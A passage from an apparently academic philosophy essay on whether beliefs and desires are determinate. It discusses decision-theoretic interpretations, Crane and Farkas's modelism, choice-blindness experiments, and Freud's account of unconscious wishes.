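On the first interpretation, Lena thinks all four outcomes are equally likely, and she would dislike the worst exactly as much as she would like the best. On the second, she is an optimist who strongly dreads disaster. She thinks the best outcome is three times as likely as the worst, but she would dislike the worst three times as much as she would like the best.

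Her preferences are the same on both interpretations. For example, the proposition that she gets an offer of some kind, which covers the first two rows, has a desirability of 0.75 on the first interpretation and about 0.55 on the second. The proposition that she either gets a permanent post or gets no offer but keeps her present job has a desirability of 0.25 on the first and about 0.22 on the second. So she prefers the first proposition on both.

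This works for every pair of propositions. For each outcome, P′ times U′ equals P times U, because the factor 0.5U + 1 cancels out. In the fraction that gives the desirability of a proposition A, the numerator therefore stays the same, and the denominator changes from P(A) to P(A)(0.5U(A) + 1). The new desirability is U(A)/(0.5U(A) + 1), which increases with U(A) when U(A) is above −2, so the ranking stays the same.

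We could also replace 0.5 in the formulas with any other number between −1 and 1. With −0.5, Lena is a pessimist who thinks the worst outcome is three times as likely as the best. Davidson's comparison with temperature is misleading here, because converting Celsius to Fahrenheit never changes which of two days was warmer. Lena's interpretations disagree about which of two outcomes she thinks is more likely, which is an ordinary question about her beliefs.

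Offering Lena a bet would not settle the question either. If she could really make the bet, whether she makes it is part of how things turn out, so each of the four outcomes splits in two. We can apply the same formulas to the eight new outcomes, and both interpretations will imply the same choice about the bet. As with Omar, the value of the winnings can vary with the outcome in a way that offsets the change in probability.

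Lena's preferences do reveal something about her confidence. Broome describes a way to test whether a person thinks two propositions are equally likely, when she finds them equally desirable and they cannot both be true. We combine each of them, using "or", with a third proposition that excludes both and is more or less desirable than they are. The combination containing the likelier proposition will be closer to the desirability the two share, so if the person is indifferent between the combinations, she thinks the two propositions are equally likely. The result of this test is the same under every interpretation of Lena. But her preferences don't settle how likely she thinks good outcomes are compared with bad ones, which is much of what we mean by calling someone an optimist.

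Having only four outcomes is a simplification. In Ethan Bolker's axiomatic version of the theory, every possible proposition divides into more specific ones without end, so no proposition is true in just one world. But Broome says that even when a person has a preference between every pair of propositions in such a system, her preferences fix her desirabilities only up to transformations of this general kind, which he calls fractional linear.

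### What would break the tie?

Several kinds of further fact would break the tie between Lena's interpretations. If it is simply true that she thinks the best and worst outcomes equally likely, only the first interpretation is left. The tie would also disappear if there were no limit to how good or bad an outcome could be for her. The formulas work only if every new probability is positive, and with the number 0.5, an outcome with a desirability of −3 would get a negative probability. We could use a smaller number, but if desirabilities have no limit in either direction, only zero works, and using zero leaves the first interpretation unchanged.

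Another way to break the tie is to ask Lena about more artificial gambles, as in Leonard Savage's decision theory. Would she rather have a free holiday if she gets the permanent post, or the same holiday if she loses her job? If she prefers the first gamble, she presumably thinks the permanent post is more likely. *Word and Object* had no such method. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* notes that Savage's conditions give a unique probability function, although they require infinitely many states of the world.

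The inference assumes that the holiday is worth as much to Lena after she loses her job as after she gets the post, and the interpretations of her differ on exactly this sort of thing. Savage's method also requires people to consider strange gambles. In one of Broome's examples, the gamble gives fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads, though coin tosses don't affect the weather. Jeffrey thought the main advantage of his theory was that it did not need such gambles.

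Even Savage's unique answer depends on an assumption about how beliefs and desires combine. Suppose his method gives an outcome probability p. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* considers replacing p with other measures, such as 9p + 1. We can use this measure and keep Lena's preferences the same if we change the rule for combining it with desirability. For each outcome, we multiply the measure by the desirability and subtract the desirability, then we add up the results. Each result is nine times what it was in the usual calculation, so the ranking is unchanged. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, expected utility theorists often take probabilities to measure how confident someone is, but nothing in the mathematics forces them to.

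A less technical way to find out what Lena thinks is to see what surprises her. If losing her job would surprise her much more than getting the permanent post, the second interpretation looks better, and we did not learn this from her preferences. Her passing thoughts and what she says to friends are relevant too. So the example shows that preferences alone do not determine beliefs, but not that two interpretations would still be tied once we knew everything about her. Dennett and Davidson can reply that these other facts also need interpretation. That is true of what she says, but less obviously true of whether she is surprised.

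### What does Juliet believe?

Philosophers who disagree about belief often test their views on Eric Schwitzgebel's example of Juliet, a white professor who sincerely says that all races are equally intelligent but treats her students in ways that suggest she does not think so. Crane and Farkas list several possible descriptions of people like her. Juliet might judge that the races are equally intelligent without believing it, her belief might change from one situation to another, or she might have two contradictory beliefs.

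A realist about stored representations can say that one of these descriptions is correct, even if we never find out which. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum are realists of this kind, according to Crane and Farkas. They identify beliefs with representations in memory and explain mismatches like Juliet's by fragmentation, as in the account that gave Sam two contradictory beliefs. This view gives psychologists something to look for. It could also settle which interpretation of Lena is correct, if she had stored a representation of the permanent post as more likely than redundancy. But a realist has to show that such a representation exists and explain what gives it that content.

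In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel treats Juliet as another borderline case, in between believing and not believing that the races are equally intelligent. Her case differs from a tie like Lena's, where two complete descriptions both fit perfectly, because "she believes it" and "she does not believe it" both fit Juliet badly.

Crane and Farkas offer two fuller descriptions of Juliet. On the first, she believes that the races are equally intelligent but prefers white students, and lets her likes and dislikes affect how she evaluates people. On the second, she keeps her likes and dislikes out of her evaluations but is in two minds about whether the races are equally intelligent. They think we may find one description more helpful, but that her dispositions may not settle which is correct.

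Crane and Farkas also disagree with Schwitzgebel about when we can attribute a belief. He thinks that in an in-between case it is a mistake either to attribute the belief or to deny it outright. They think we can attribute a belief or desire as long as we can give a plausible model of the person that includes it. They apply this to two friends who disagree about whether Maja wants to emigrate. Both friends might explain and predict much of what she does, and it need not be that only one of them is right.

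But their descriptions of Juliet do not seem to fit her equally well. They suggest checking whether her likes and dislikes affect her judgement in matters unrelated to race. They also say that evidence and argument can dislodge a belief but may do little to change a preference. So if Juliet started treating her students fairly after reading more research on intelligence, we would have a reason to prefer the second description. The results of such tests might be mixed. Each description would then be wrong about some of what Juliet does, like the two rules for the row of lamps. Juliet is therefore a better example of Dennett's indeterminacy than of Davidson's.

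Crane and Farkas acknowledge a debt to Dennett, and accept that when we attribute beliefs, we look for "real patterns" in a person's dispositions. They disagree with him about conscious thoughts, to which he also applies interpretationism. Crane thinks this cannot work because interpreting is itself a mental activity. If a thought gets its content only when someone interprets it, then the interpreter's thought needs another interpreter, and so on. Crane avoids this regress by holding that conscious acts of interpretation have content of their own.

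This objection is not decisive against Dennett, because he requires only that a believer's behaviour be predictable by someone who treats it as having beliefs. Behaviour can be predictable even if nobody ever predicts it, just as a mountain can be climbable before anyone climbs it, so there need be no endless series of interpreters. But Dennett faces a related problem. Saying that someone could interpret a thing does little to explain what it is for anything to have content, since interpreting already involves thoughts with content.

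### Useful fictions

In the 1980s, the main alternative to Fodor's realism was eliminativism, the view that there are no beliefs. According to Machcewicz-Grad and Tarnowski in *Unreal Beliefs*, eliminativists at the time saw belief as a relic of an outdated theory that a mature cognitive science would replace. Fictionalists also doubt that reports of beliefs are literally true, but want to keep making them because they are useful.

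Adam Toon is a fictionalist of this sort. He adapts Wilfrid Sellars's story about an imaginary community whose members can talk only about what everyone can observe, such as what people do and say. One of them, Jones, proposes a theory that people also have silent inner episodes, called thoughts, which resemble speech. In Toon's version, Crane and Farkas explain, Jones invents a game of make-believe instead of a theory. People in the community pretend that there are such episodes because it helps them make sense of one another.

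Crane and Farkas find this implausible for conscious episodes. Jones would not need to watch his neighbours to get the idea of a headache, since he has had headaches himself. They think he would instead have to work out that people also have beliefs and desires while their minds are on other things. Other philosophers have pointed out that Toon's view also faces a regress. Pretending is a state of mind, so if all states of mind are fictional, the pretending that was supposed to explain the fiction is fictional too. Crane and Farkas avoid the regress because they think the conscious act of attributing a belief is real.

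Crane and Farkas still need more than conscious acts to stop the regress. Someone who attributes a desire to Maja has to understand the word "desire", and still understands it when asleep. If this understanding were also just part of a model, we could ask who had made that model. Crane and Farkas can answer that the dispositions involved in understanding a word are real, and that only their division into separate states belongs to the model. So the reality of these unconscious dispositions matters as much for stopping the regress as that of conscious episodes.

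### Too many facts, or none?

Majeed takes Crane to mean that no facts decide between competing reports of what a person believes, and concludes that Crane must be an interpretationist about belief. This reading seems to conflict with Crane's claim that there are *too many* psychological facts about Sam. In the 2015 paper, Crane also denied that what people believe is "simply" a matter of interpretation.

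There can be many facts about what Sam is disposed to do and feel even if no further fact settles whether "he believes that his son is a great artist" is the right summary of them. Similarly, an exact count of a man's hairs may not settle whether he is bald.

Crane needs an extra premise to rule out such a further fact, as Majeed says, but it doesn't have to be interpretationism. Crane and Farkas agree with Schwitzgebel that a person's unconscious psychology is nothing more than the totality of her dispositions. This is a claim about what the mind contains, and Schwitzgebel holds it without thinking that interpretation makes anything true.

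But Crane and Farkas do not stick to this premise. In *Mental fact and mental fiction*, they say that the worldview *grounds* a person's dispositions. The chemical structure of salt grounds its disposition to dissolve, and chemists can study that structure as well as the disposition. If something similar grounds Sam's dispositions, it may have a structure that favours one report over another. Crane leaves open whether we could describe the worldview in terms of the brain, so he cannot rule out such a structure. To show that there is no fact about what Sam believes, he would have to argue that whatever grounds Sam's dispositions is as mixed as they are, or is irrelevant to what Sam believes.

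### Are reports of beliefs true or false?

Crane seems to have changed his mind about whether these reports are true. In 2015 he wrote that such a report can be "perfectly true", and in 2017 he still counted many of them as true. But in *Mental fact and mental fiction*, he and Farkas say that many of the beliefs, desires and character traits we attribute are not real. They call themselves minimal fictionalists, meaning that they think some of the key claims we make about people's minds are literally false but still worth making. In their other 2022 paper, they ask whether there really are such things as beliefs, and their simple answer is "yes".

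Part of the explanation is that the papers set different standards for truth. In the 2017 paper, a report can be true if it picks out some aspect of a person's worldview. In *Mental fact and mental fiction*, the person must have the dispositions that go with the state. One of Crane and Farkas's examples shows how hard this standard is to meet. A hotel guest moves from the first floor to the seventh, and later gets into the lift and presses the button for the first floor. She knows that her room is on the seventh floor, but she lacks some of the dispositions we would expect of someone who believes this. If that makes the report of her belief false, few reports of beliefs are true. But Crane and Farkas are also willing to say that human beliefs allow for slips like this, in which case the report can be true.

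Reports of character traits raise the same question. Some people are shy at work and talkative at home. Crane and Farkas think that probably no one is shy in every situation, but that calling people shy still helps us understand them. We could say that "she is shy" is literally false, or that it is true because nobody who says it means she is shy everywhere. The second option seems more natural to me for traits, and we could treat reports of beliefs in a similar way.

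The answer depends largely on what people mean when they talk about beliefs. *Rethinking Folk Realism About Beliefs* gives the example "She quit smoking because she believed it was hurting her health". Krzysztof Posłajko thinks people ordinarily conceive of a belief as a concrete cause of behaviour. If he is right, the sentence is false unless some particular thing in the woman caused her to quit. But if speakers mean only that her quitting fits a pattern in what she thinks and does, the sentence can be true even if the pattern has no single cause.

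A looser standard would not resolve the dispute about Maja, though. One friend says that she wants to emigrate and the other says that she does not, so they cannot both be right in the ordinary sense. Crane and Farkas could say that both claims are false but useful, or that each is correct only within a model. They explain the second option by comparing models to novels. It is correct to say that the Dashwoods in *Sense and Sensibility* are sisters and incorrect to say that they are cousins, although neither claim states an actual fact. They add that a novelist may depart from the truth to tell a better story, whereas someone modelling a mind should do so only because the truth is too complicated or unknown. They therefore prefer the name "modelism" to "fictionalism".

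So Crane can keep his earlier view that many reports are true, including the report that Maja believes her name is Maja, but he cannot say that both sides are right in every dispute between good models. If both friends have good models of Maja, at least one of those models contains a false claim about what she wants.

### Realism about conscious episodes only

Critics have also objected that combining realism about conscious judgements with a pragmatic treatment of standing beliefs conflicts with how judging seems to the person doing it. When Juliet judges that the races are equally intelligent, she takes herself to be saying what she believes, not constructing a convenient model of her dispositions. Crane and Farkas can reply that she may be wrong. But their argument that conscious episodes are real relies on how those episodes seem to us, so they need to explain why we should trust appearances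 in one case and not in the other.

Another objection is that anyone who thinks we have privileged access to our conscious minds should also give a realist explanation of people like Juliet. If her judgement is real, so is the conflict between her judgement and her behaviour, and a model does not explain it just by being useful. Crane and Farkas have a better reply to this objection. They think Juliet's dispositions are real too, so they can say that these cause her behaviour. Only whether we call some of them a belief or a preference depends on what is useful.

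The hardest objection for Crane and Farkas concerns deliberation. People deliberate from what they already believe and want, and they expect to keep accepting their conclusion after they stop thinking about it. Crane and Farkas say that people's reasons for acting are best understood as standing states, and that identifying these reasons may involve as much simplification as identifying any other standing state. A person's deliberation would then be real, but some of the reasons she relied on might exist only in a model of her. Crane and Farkas could reply that her worldview really causes her conclusion, and that only its division into separate reasons belongs to the model. That would explain why she reached the conclusion, but it would not show that her reasons supported it. To support it, they would need to be definite enough to support one conclusion and not another.

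## When people work out what they believe or want, do they discover it or decide it?

Maja's friends Ali and Sofia, who are about to emigrate, disagree about whether she wants to emigrate too. Ali thinks she wants to stay, though he knows she is unhappy with several things in her life. Sofia thinks she wants to leave but is too anxious about uprooting her family and starting again. When they visit to say goodbye, they ask her. Ten years earlier, Maja would have said at once that she wanted to stay, because she had a good job, a family and friends, and loved her country. Now she has to think. The country's politics have deteriorated and begun to affect her and her friends, and she works as a doctor in an underfunded, demoralised health service. She remembers feeling excited and slightly envious when she heard that Ali and Sofia were going, and it occurs to her that she may have been reading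 foreign job adverts out of more than idle curiosity. She concludes that she wants to live in another country.

Crane and Farkas claim that before Maja asked herself the question, there was "no hard fact" about whether she had the desire. Maja's dispositions were mixed, and Ali and Sofia had competing models of them. When Maja interprets herself, she produces a model too, but hers also changes the dispositions it describes. Crane and Farkas therefore reject the natural description of the case, that Maja has found out something about herself and that Sofia was right.

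In *The Limits of the Doxastic*, Crane and Farkas claim that there is no sharp line between finding out what you believe and making up your mind. They accept that some cases are clear. If you try to think of the German word for "hope" and *Hoffnung* comes to mind, you already knew it. Sally's case is less clear. She buys milk despite what she knows about dairy farms. If she reflects on what she knows, she might conclude that she does not really think cows matter enough for her to change her habits, or she might conclude that she has strong views about their suffering and become a vegan. Crane and Farkas think we need not call one of these a discovery and the other a decision.

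Crane and Farkas give a similar example for desires. You want something to drink but don't know what. You try one drink, then another, and feel at once that the second is what you wanted all along. Perhaps you did want that drink, or perhaps you wanted something less specific, which it happened to satisfy. They say there need not be a fact about which is true. The example doesn't quite establish this, because we could investigate by offering you other drinks. If several of them would have given you the same feeling, you probably had a less specific desire, which could still be definite.

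### How Maja's answer changes her

Crane had already argued in 2017 that putting a belief into words can make a person's later dispositions more determinate. He described the content of a belief as "coming into being as we probe", a phrase Michael Dummett had used about mathematics. Maja's case shows how this might happen. As she reflects, she treats some considerations as important and others as unimportant, which may strengthen some of her preferences and weaken others. Afterwards, she remembers telling herself that she wants to leave, and this memory affects what she does next. She may start looking into schools and house prices, though she may still decide that a move would be too hard on her children and put the idea aside for a few years.

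All of this is plausible, but Maja could still have had a definite desire beforehand. Measuring a tyre's pressure lets out a little air, but the tyre had a definite pressure before anyone measured it. Similarly, someone who has wanted to emigrate for a year might want it more after telling friends. A defender of the standard view can therefore accept that self-interpretation changes people and add that it strengthened a desire Maja already had. Crane and Farkas come close to saying this themselves when they call her interest in job adverts a manifestation of her "nascent desire".

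Crane and Farkas also deny that a person can acquire a desire just by attributing it to herself. Perhaps Maja has always been too impressed by Sofia's choices and, because Sofia is moving, has convinced herself that she wants to move too. A model of Maja without this desire would then explain more of what she does, and Crane and Farkas would call her conclusion self-deception. So even if Maja partly decides what she wants, she can be wrong about it.

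### Was her answer already fixed?

Crane and Farkas raise an objection to their own view. Maja's dispositions presumably include dispositions to judge her own state of mind. So even before anyone asked her, it seems to have been true that she would conclude, if asked, that she wanted to leave. This is very close to saying that she already had the desire. Crane and Farkas reply that the objection ignores free agency. Maja can freely choose to emphasise some things about herself and suppress others, so her dispositions alone do not determine what she concludes.

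This reply is the weakest part of their argument. Compatibilists hold that a choice can be free even if the person's character and circumstances made it inevitable. If compatibilists are right, Maja could interpret herself freely even though her answer was fixed in advance. Crane and Farkas therefore seem to need a stronger kind of freedom, which would allow Maja to reach a different conclusion with exactly the same dispositions and situation. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone has this kind of freedom, and Crane and Farkas do not argue that we do. They could reply that they said only that her dispositions *alone* do not determine her answer, since it also depends on who asks her and what kind of day she has had. But the objector can then say that her dispositions and these circumstances together fixed her answer.

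Even the stronger kind of freedom would not show that Maja's desire was indefinite. A witness who knows exactly what he saw is free to say something else. Similarly, Maja could have had a definite desire to leave and still have freely dwelt on the attractions of staying until she believed she wanted to stay.

Crane and Farkas can answer the objection without mentioning freedom. The objection assumes that if reflection would lead a person to an attitude, she more or less has that attitude already. This is not true of beliefs. If someone asks Ana to multiply 17 by 23, she will come to believe that the answer is 391 only when she has worked it out, even though she already knew everything she needed for the calculation and we could have predicted the result. Maja may likewise have been ready to form the desire to leave without yet having it.

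By itself, this comparison suggests that Maja definitely lacked the desire, which Crane and Farkas also deny. But they can add that her disposition to answer "leave" when two departing friends ask her is only one of many. Suppose her mother had asked her over a family lunch whether she could imagine living far away. Maja might have thought about her parents and her children's school, and concluded that she wanted to stay. Both answers could have been fully determined, and it might still be arbitrary to pick one of them as what she wanted all along. So even if her answer to Ali and Sofia was inevitable, we need to ask how easily she would have answered differently if the question had come up in another way. Psychologists can investigate this, unlike the dispute about free will.

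### Moran on weighing reasons

When Maja asks herself whether she wants to leave, she thinks partly about politics and hospitals. Richard Moran's 2001 theory of self-knowledge explains how she can learn about her own mind by thinking about such things. As Crane and Farkas describe the theory, people can have authoritative knowledge of their beliefs and desires if they commit themselves to believing and wanting what they have reason to believe and want. Because of this commitment, they can learn what they actually believe or want by working out what the reasons support.

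This explains why discovering and deciding are hard to separate, since a person does both by weighing the same reasons. But if the reasons persuade Maja to leave, she learns only what she wants at the end of her reflection. She would reach the same conclusion whether she had wanted to leave for months or had wanted to stay until that evening. Someone can therefore accept Moran's theory and still think there was a definite fact about what Maja wanted beforehand, although weighing reasons would not tell her what it was.

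Crane and Farkas agree that people often find out what they want by considering reasons, but they think Moran expects people to be more rational than they are. They also point out that Maja uses another kind of evidence. She has been reading job adverts, which suggests that she wants to emigrate but gives her no reason to. She can also be wrong about her reasons. She may tell herself that she wants to move to give her children a better future. She does want that for them, but dissatisfaction with her own life may be a stronger motive, and a friend who realised this could explain her behaviour better than she can.

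Moran's method also seems more reliable for beliefs than for desires. If Maja sees overwhelming evidence that it is raining, she will almost certainly believe it. But she could list excellent reasons for emigrating and find that she still does not want to go. She would learn this by noticing her reluctance, even though she knew she had good reason to want to go.

### Explaining a choice you did not make

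In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues described an experiment in which participants chose the more attractive of two women's faces from photographs. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked them to explain their choice, but in three of the trials used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants objected at the time in only 13 per cent of these trials. In most of the others, they gave reasons for preferring the face they had rejected. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* adds that these reasons did not differ significantly from those given for real choices on measures such as certainty, specificity and emotionality. Johansson and his colleagues called the effect choice blindness.

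Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, found the same effect in a supermarket. Shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas and said which they preferred. The experimenters secretly switched the contents of the containers, then asked the shoppers to sample their choice again and explain it. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches overall. Even when one jam was cinnamon-apple and the other bitter grapefruit, they detected no more than half.

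These experiments are a reason to be careful with Maja's explanation of why she wants to leave. People can explain a preference fluently even when they expressed the opposite one a moment earlier, so a fluent explanation is poor evidence that the reasons were there all along. The evidence about the preferences themselves is less clear. A shopper who doesn't object to the switch may have had no preference between the jams, may have had a slight preference and forgotten which jam she chose, or may have noticed the switch and decided not to mention it.

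Grassi and colleagues tested the last possibility. In their first experiment, 41 people looked at 30 pairs of colour photographs and guessed which one in each pair had been rated more beautiful in a competition. A computer later showed them the photograph they had chosen, except in eight trials, when it showed the one they had rejected. When they had to explain their choice, the participants objected to 56 per cent of these swaps. Afterwards, the experimenters told them about the swaps and asked them to pick out the pairs involved. They picked out 83 per cent of the swaps they had not objected to, and wrongly picked fewer than one other pair each on average. Of the ten participants who had never objected, nine said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment, and eight said they had gone along with the swaps and given reasons for the picture they were looking at.

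The experimenters also measured the participants' pupils, which widen when people are surprised. The pupils widened more at swapped photographs than at the ones participants had chosen, including when the participant said nothing about the swap.

In a second experiment, 23 people judged black-and-white photographs of faces, as in the original study. They objected to 60 per cent of the swaps, but later picked out only 29 per cent of the others. So Grassi and colleagues have good evidence that many people notice swaps without saying so, but weaker evidence for the kind of picture Johansson used. Being told about the swaps may also have helped participants identify them. Someone could look at a pair, see that she liked the photograph she had *not* explained, and infer that the computer had swapped it. In that case she may not have noticed the swap at the time, but she would still have held her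 original opinion.

Participants objected far less often in an experiment by Wu (2026), reported in the preprint *Aligning to Illusions*. Wu asked 50 people to choose the better of two answers written by an AI system. In four trials per person, the next page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen and asked them to justify the choice. Participants failed to report 91 per cent of these 200 swaps. One participant had chosen an answer that traced Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus. After the swap, the participant praised the other answer as specific and accurate, although it said that Lucifer was a planet.

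But some of Wu's participants gave justifications that fitted their original answer, and 40 per cent of them showed some awareness of the swaps. Wu accepts that some people may have noticed without objecting. The task also made swaps hard to notice, because participants saw only one answer when they wrote their justification and had to compare it with their memory of an unfamiliar text.

None of these studies directly measures whether a person had a preference before she chose. Someone can form a preference on the spot and remember it perfectly, or prefer one jam to another for years and forget which sample she pointed to. Grassi and colleagues give us reason to think that people remember their choices better than the earlier studies suggested, but their results don't show whether those choices expressed preferences people already had.

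### When a false report changes a preference

If self-interpretation changes people's dispositions, a mistaken interpretation should be able to change them too. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, tested this with pairs of faces. When participants were shown the face they had rejected as if they had chosen it, they rated it higher and were more likely to choose it when they saw the pair again.

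In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) asked 140 people at Lund University to mark on a line how far they agreed with 12 political statements about health care, education and the environment, such as that the Swedish state should take over responsibility for elementary schools from local authorities. The experimenter then went through four of the answers with each participant on a tablet, which had secretly moved two of them to the opposite half of the line. For example, someone who had agreed with a statement might see her answer marked only 25 per cent of the way towards complete agreement. Participants could press a button to correct any answer, and they corrected about half of the altered ones.

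Half of the participants only had to confirm what each answer said, while the others also had to explain why they held that view. When everyone rated the same issues again a few minutes later, both groups had shifted towards the false answers, and the shift was still there when they repeated the ratings about a week later. The shift was considerably larger among those who had given explanations. A second experiment with 232 people replicated these results.

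This is the best experimental support for Crane and Farkas's claim that self-interpretation changes the person who does it. Participants who argued for an opinion they had not expressed came to hold it more than participants who had only read it out did. The effect may not last as long for every kind of preference. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) found an increased preference for the swapped-in face shortly after the choice, but Strandberg and colleagues note that the increase had disappeared a week later.

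Psychologists had studied the effects of choosing long before these experiments. The Association for Psychological Science's *Current Decisions Shape Your Future Preferences* describes a person who rates Athens and Paris equally highly, has to choose one for a holiday, and afterwards rates the one he chose higher. The choice seems to have changed his preference, though he may have slightly preferred that city from the start.

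Suppose Ines rates Athens and Paris 7 out of 10 today, but her ratings over many days would average 7.5 for Athens and 6.5 for Paris. She will probably choose Athens, and when she rates the cities again, her ratings will probably be nearer to those averages. Choosing Athens will then seem to have made her like it more and Paris less, even if her preference never changed. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, a methodological review, explains that this problem disappears if the choice does not reflect the person's preferences. One way to ensure this is to have people choose without knowing what the options are.

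*I Choose, Therefore I Like* describes an experiment in which Tali Sharot, Cristina Velasquez and Raymond Dolan used such a "blind" choice. Participants thought they were choosing based on subliminal information, but the options were dummies, so their preferences could not have guided the choice. They still rated an option higher after they were told they had chosen it, but not when they thought a computer had made the choice. So choosing something can make people like it more, provided they believe the choice was their own.

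But the participants had rated the options before choosing, and the experiment does not rule out that these first ratings expressed preferences they already had. A study by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, which Wu recounts, gives a clearer case of a preference that people made up. People compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. They explained their choice by supposed differences between the stockings and never mentioned position. Since the pairs were identical, nobody could have had a hidden preference for one because of its quality.

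### No hidden depths

Nick Chater, a psychologist who worked with Johansson and Hall on some of the choice blindness research, draws a stronger conclusion than Crane. In *The Mind Is Flat* (2018), he argues that people have no hidden store of beliefs and desires that introspection could uncover. When someone asks us what we want, our brain improvises an answer, and we mistake it for a report of something that was already there. Chater illustrates this with Anna Karenina. Tolstoy's text may not settle whether she really wanted to die when she threw herself under the train, and there are no facts about Anna beyond the text. Chater thinks the hidden motives of real people are no different, because a real person who survived such an attempt and tried to explain it would only be improvising.

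Crane and Farkas agree with Chater that Maja's answer is not a report of a ready-made desire. But they think her worldview is real and that some simple reports fit it well. Chater thinks we have no such unconscious picture of the world.

If all our answers are improvised, Chater has to explain why many of them hardly change. Strandberg and colleagues cite a study in which people's party allegiance stayed the same over almost four decades. A chapter Chater co-wrote, *Preference Change through Choice* (Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2012), describes a choice in which one option is a death sentence, and says that no "social-psychology shenanigans" could make anyone prefer it.

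Chater explains that we tend to repeat ourselves because we improvise from memories of what we thought and did before. This is reasonable, but it narrows the gap between his view and Schwitzgebel's. If the traces of Maja's past thoughts reliably lead her to say that she wants her children to be happy, and to act and feel accordingly, then on Schwitzgebel's view she has that desire even when she is asleep. Chater can still deny that she has a separate inner state with the content of that sentence, but so can Crane and Schwitzgebel.

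He also has to explain what Maja did before her friends asked her. She kept reading job adverts without telling herself that she wanted to move. Each time, she may have had a passing thought, such as that it would be interesting to see what hospitals abroad pay doctors. That thought could explain why she opened a particular advert, but not why such thoughts kept occurring to her. Whatever explains why they recurred was there before she interpreted herself, even if "she wants to leave" does not describe it accurately.

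### No preference, a weak preference or a conflict

It is hard to tell from most of these experiments whether people had no attitude beforehand or had a weak one that they knew little about, because in either case we would expect them to accept many swaps, explain the swapped choices readily, and change their minds afterwards. The experiments with identical stockings and blind choices do rule out an existing preference as the cause of the choice, but only because people could not have had a relevant preference between the options, so they show that we can make up preferences but not that we always do.

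Some results do favour the view that people have weak preferences before they choose. In both of Grassi and colleagues' experiments, participants were more likely to object to a swap if they had been more confident in their choice. With faces, each extra point of confidence raised the odds of an objection by about 70 per cent, and participants objected less often when the two faces were similarly attractive. Grassi and colleagues also cite a study in which children who had chosen between familiar brands of chocolate detected about 85 per cent of the swaps, and others in which people were more likely to detect false answers about subjects on which they had strong attitudes. We would expect these results if people bring preferences of different strengths to the experiment. The experiments with pictures are weaker evidence than the one with chocolate, because someone can be confident in a preference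 she formed a few seconds earlier.

A better test would start before anyone asks the question. Suppose psychologists recorded how often a large number of doctors looked at jobs abroad, then asked some of them about emigrating in a conversation about salaries and others in a conversation about their parents. If the earlier browsing predicted their answers equally well in both conversations, many of them probably already had a desire to leave, however weak. If only the topic of conversation predicted their answers, it would be more reasonable to say that they made up their minds on the spot.

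But Maja may not fit either description. Unlike someone who can hardly tell two jams apart, she cares a great deal about her work, her friends and her children. Her dispositions may be strong but conflicting, which could make her answer depend on who asks just as much as having no preference would. We can tell these two cases apart by adding a small incentive. A shopper who has no preference between two jams will take whichever is 50 cents cheaper. If Maja had no preference between leaving and staying, an extra 50 euros a month in a foreign job should decide the matter. If she is torn, it would probably make no difference.

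We can learn little about people who are torn from the experiments on choice blindness, because, as Grassi and colleagues point out, most of them use choices that don't matter personally to the participants. The political study comes closest. Strandberg and colleagues found that people with better analytical skills corrected more of the false answers, but that political involvement made no difference. If people accepted false answers only because their attitudes were weak, we might expect those who were more involved in politics to correct more. Perhaps people who follow politics closely have stronger opinions but also know more arguments for the other side, so they can defend either answer when they see it under their own name.

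## Does a psychoanalytic interpretation uncover an unconscious wish or give it its form?

Maja put her own desire into words, but in psychoanalysis the analyst often does this for the patient, telling her that she wants something she has never admitted to wanting. Freud believed such an interpretation could be correct about a wish the patient had before anyone mentioned it. But he also described unconscious thought in a way that makes it hard to see how any sentence could match it.

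### Thinking without "not"

In *The Unconscious* (1915), Freud wrote that the core of the repressed system consists of wishful impulses. LacanOnline explains that when two of these impulses have incompatible aims, they combine to form a compromise. The system contains no negation, no doubt and no degrees of certainty, only ideas with more or less psychical energy attached to them. This energy moves easily between ideas. In displacement, all of one idea's energy moves to another. In condensation, the energy of several ideas collects in one, so a single figure in a dream may stand for several people. According to the Freud Museum London, Freud thought the system was highly organised and followed laws.

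Suppose an analyst says that Ana wants her husband not to come home. If her unconscious wish contains nothing equivalent to "not", the analyst has added it. The wish may be more like a picture of the flat with nobody else in it. Such a picture can be very detailed and still fit the captions "he has gone", "she lives alone" and "she has the evening to herself", so anyone who writes a caption has to choose. Likewise, a wish without negation need not be vague, but a sentence about it will be more specific on some points than the wish is.

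Freud's repressed system has no doubt or certainty, and this affects the verb in a report of its contents more than the "that" clause. We distinguish between suspecting that a marriage is over and being sure of it. Nothing in the system corresponds to this difference, because an idea's greater strength there does not mean that the person considers it more probable. The system therefore does not contain beliefs in the ordinary sense.

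Displacement and condensation are a more serious obstacle, because they affect what a wish is about. A patient might dream of shouting at a man who has her father's beard and her employer's voice. An analyst could report that she is angry with her father, with her employer, or with men in authority. If the energy of one idea can pass to another, there may be no single person she is really angry with.

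Freud also held that an unconscious idea is only a presentation of a thing, derived from memories of it. The idea can become conscious once it is joined to a presentation of the corresponding words, and repression works by keeping the two apart. On this view, an analyst who puts a repressed wish into a sentence supplies the words that repression had withheld. The wish could still have been definite without them, just as a dog can want to catch one particular cat without having a word for it.

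LacanOnline retells an example from Freud that shows why it matters who supplies the words. A woman complained that her eyes were not right and were twisted. She explained that her lover was an "eye-twister", a German expression for a deceiver, and that he had twisted her eyes, so that she now saw the world with different eyes. Freud considered this typical of schizophrenia. A hysterical patient, he wrote, would have rolled her eyes convulsively without any conscious thoughts about it, then or later. An analyst could attribute to both women the reproach that their lover had deceived them, but would have to supply all the wording for the hysterical patient, whereas the first woman had made the connection in her own words.

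### Why did Freud report particular wishes?

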